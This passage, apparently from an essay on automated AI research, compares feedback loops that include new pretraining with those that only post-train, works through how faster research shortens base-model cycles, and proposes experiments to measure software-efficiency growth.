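A company has little reason to choose between the two kinds of progress, because it can post-train its current model into a better researcher and then use that model to design the next base model. If Pachocki is right that other methods mostly harness the intelligence created by pretraining, this mixed loop is more important than one without new pretraining.

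Some of the work suits agents well. Ryan Greenblatt, whom the Dwarkesh Podcast article cites, observes that many past improvements in pretraining data came from the kind of trial automated researchers could run, such as training small models on different selections of text and comparing the results. LM2LM has already done something similar for small models by training a language model to propose changes to pretraining.

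The mixed loop differs in three ways from one that avoids pretraining. Its ceiling can rise, because each new base model gives post-training more to work with. Its rounds are longer. It also needs enough chips for a large training run, so the findings of Gundlach and colleagues apply to it directly.

Suppose a company normally spends 12 months on research for a new base model and three months pretraining it. If post-training makes its AI researchers eight times as productive, the research takes 1.5 months. The company then produces a new base model every 4.5 months instead of every 15, or 3.3 times as often. It could also use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the training run. In Forethought's median case, doing this means the pace of progress doubles after about six software doublings instead of about five.

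The distinction affects how to read reports from the leading companies. METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration could be right even if post-training alone would soon have stalled. Anthropic's computing power was also growing, so its progress doesn't show what a feedback loop could do with a fixed supply of chips.

### Experiments that could test the arguments

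In Tadepalli's model, knowing the true growth rate of software efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Ho would like software efficiency estimates for post-training in particular.

Cunningham and colleagues propose experiments inside AI companies. A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power to find out how well one can replace the other. Doing this with people would be expensive, so AI agents could supply the labour. The company could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both, which would be cheaper still. To measure the benefit of a better model, it could give some researchers the new version and others the old one, then compare their output.

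Other experiments would test how much the results depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues' comparisons should be repeated with much larger models and with RL included. The Dwarkesh Podcast researchers suggest running larger versions of their own experiment and measuring how much new high-quality data adds to both pretraining and post-training. They would also test whether expanding a small, excellent text collection with synthetic data works better than training on the original collection several times.

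A direct test of a loop without new pretraining would hold the base model and the stock of chips constant while AI agents improve everything else. *What Improves, Who Drives It* recommends tracking gains across generations, along with the time and resources each generation takes, and checking whether the gains transfer to other fields. Repeating the test on a weaker and a stronger base model would show how much the limit on improvement depends on pretraining.

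Such a test would have to run for a long time. In the growth model, the difference between an r of 0.8 and an r of 1.2 is only about a month after three doublings, and ordinary variation between runs could easily hide it. After ten doublings, the difference is a year and a half. If the base model can't be improved further before then, the experiment can't settle the value of r, but it will show how far that model can be improved without new pretraining.
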